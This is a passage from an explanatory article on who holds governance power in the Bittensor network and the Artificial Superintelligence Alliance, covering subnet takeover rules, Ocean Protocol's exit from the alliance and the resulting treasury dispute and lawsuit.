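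In a subnet with 1 million eligible tokens, a challenger with 40,000 tokens' worth of conviction could have won under a 10 per cent test if rivals held another 70,000 between them and none had more than 40,000. The challenger now needs 180,000. How fast conviction builds is also adjustable. Arbos gives a time constant of about 43 days, at which a lock reaches half its full weight after 30 days. With the 79.3 days in Taostats' table, it would reach only 32 per cent in that time. The keyholders can change these rules while holders have tokens locked to contest a subnet.

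Another upgrade, in July, changed how the network divides new TAO among subnets. It now uses each subnet's average token price instead of money flows, with a penalty for withholding miners' rewards. An October upgrade let subnet owners set their own share anywhere from zero to 33 per cent, provided miners get at least 33 per cent and validators no more than 50. An owner who used to receive 18 per cent can therefore nearly double that share without asking the subnet's token holders.

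Bittensor's promised voting system is behind schedule. In May, TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that Steeves planned to introduce on-chain governance that summer, before the Opentensor Foundation dissolved. A draft of Bittensor's documentation dated 19 June described the system as live from 24 June. But the August version of the plan still listed it as undeployed, and the release list, which covers releases through October and upcoming upgrades, includes no launch.

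TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* reported that few people took part in discussing the plan, even though it would change who can propose and approve upgrades.

Steeves has also stepped down as the Foundation's chief executive. He told the community that he would keep writing the network's code and suggesting changes, "just not with the same legal authority", according to TAO Daily's *Const Follows the Satoshi Arc, Steps Down as CEO of OpenTensor Foundation*. Resigning doesn't transfer a key, and dissolving the Foundation wouldn't either, so members need to know who will hold the three keys afterwards.

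### A merger that holders approved and an exit they did not

Token holders had a larger formal role in creating the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Three blockchain projects announced the alliance in March 2024: Fetch.ai, which builds software agents; SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services; and Ocean Protocol, which works on data sharing. They planned to merge their tokens into one. Holders of Fetch.ai's token, FET, and SingularityNET's token, AGIX, approved the plan in April.

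The merger fixed the exchange rates at 0.433350 FET per AGIX token and 0.433226 FET per OCEAN token. Fetch.ai would create about 1.48 billion new FET for these conversions, bringing the total supply to about 2.63 billion. The merged token was to be called ASI, but it was still trading as FET when the alliance began to break up.

On 9 October 2025 the Ocean Protocol Foundation resigned from the alliance and withdrew its directors with immediate effect. It said holders had converted 81 per cent of OCEAN, and more than 37,000 wallets still held about 270 million unconverted tokens. The foundation made this decision itself, and people who had exchanged OCEAN for FET because they expected a lasting alliance had no vote on it.

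A dispute over Ocean's treasury followed. Bubblemaps, a blockchain analysis firm, reported that a wallet linked to Ocean had converted about 661 million OCEAN in July 2025. At the agreed rate, that comes to

661 million × 0.433226 = 286 million FET

or about 11 per cent of the total supply. Bubblemaps traced around 270 million of these tokens to the exchange Binance and the trading firm GSR. Sending tokens to an exchange is often a step towards selling them, but the transfer alone doesn't prove a sale.

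Humayun Sheikh, Fetch.ai's chief executive, alleged that Ocean had converted and sold tokens meant for its community. He offered $250,000 for information about who had signed for the wallet of OceanDAO, the body associated with Ocean's community treasury. Ocean rejected the allegations as unfounded and said the tokens belonged not to the alliance but to Ocean Expeditions, a separate legal entity set up to hold that treasury.

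The head of a partner organisation had to offer a reward for the signers' names, which is a strong argument for publishing them in advance. Later that October, Sheikh offered to drop his claims if Ocean returned 286 million FET, and Ocean asked for a formal written proposal. They had not settled by November 2025, when Fetch.ai and several token holders sued Ocean's foundation and founders in a New York federal court, alleging that the defendants had misled the community about who controlled the tokens. The complaint does not establish that these allegations are true.

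The 2024 ballots couldn't settle the matter either, because they covered the exchange rate and not who owns the treasury or who may sell it. The conversion used the agreed rate, so the dispute is over whether those people had the right to convert and move the tokens. Holders didn't get to vote on the July 2025 transfers in those ballots or through the exit announcement.

| Network | What token holders could decide | What others decided |
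|---|---|---|
| Bittensor | Which subnets and validators to back, and since July 2026 who owns some older subnets | Changes to the code, the payment formula, the takeover rules and the date of the promised votes |
| Artificial Superintelligence Alliance | Whether to merge the tokens, by votes at Fetch.ai and SingularityNET | Ocean's exit, and the conversion and transfer of about 286 million FET |

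In both networks, holders could sell their tokens if they disliked a decision. Selling puts some pressure on those in charge, but it also passes the loss to whoever sells last, as happened to investors in Covenant's subnets. None of these powers gave holders a vote on how an AI model behaves.

A better merger ballot could have covered the treasuries as well as the exchange rate. The three projects could have named every treasury wallet and its signers, and released converted treasury tokens gradually. Releasing 286 million FET over four years would have meant about 6 million a month, which would have given holders time to object. The projects could also have required any member that wanted to leave to give six months' notice and hold a vote on what happened to its unreleased tokens. If the foundation merges its token with another project's, it should put these terms in a contract that no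 single member can change, because members can break a promise made only in a proposal's text.
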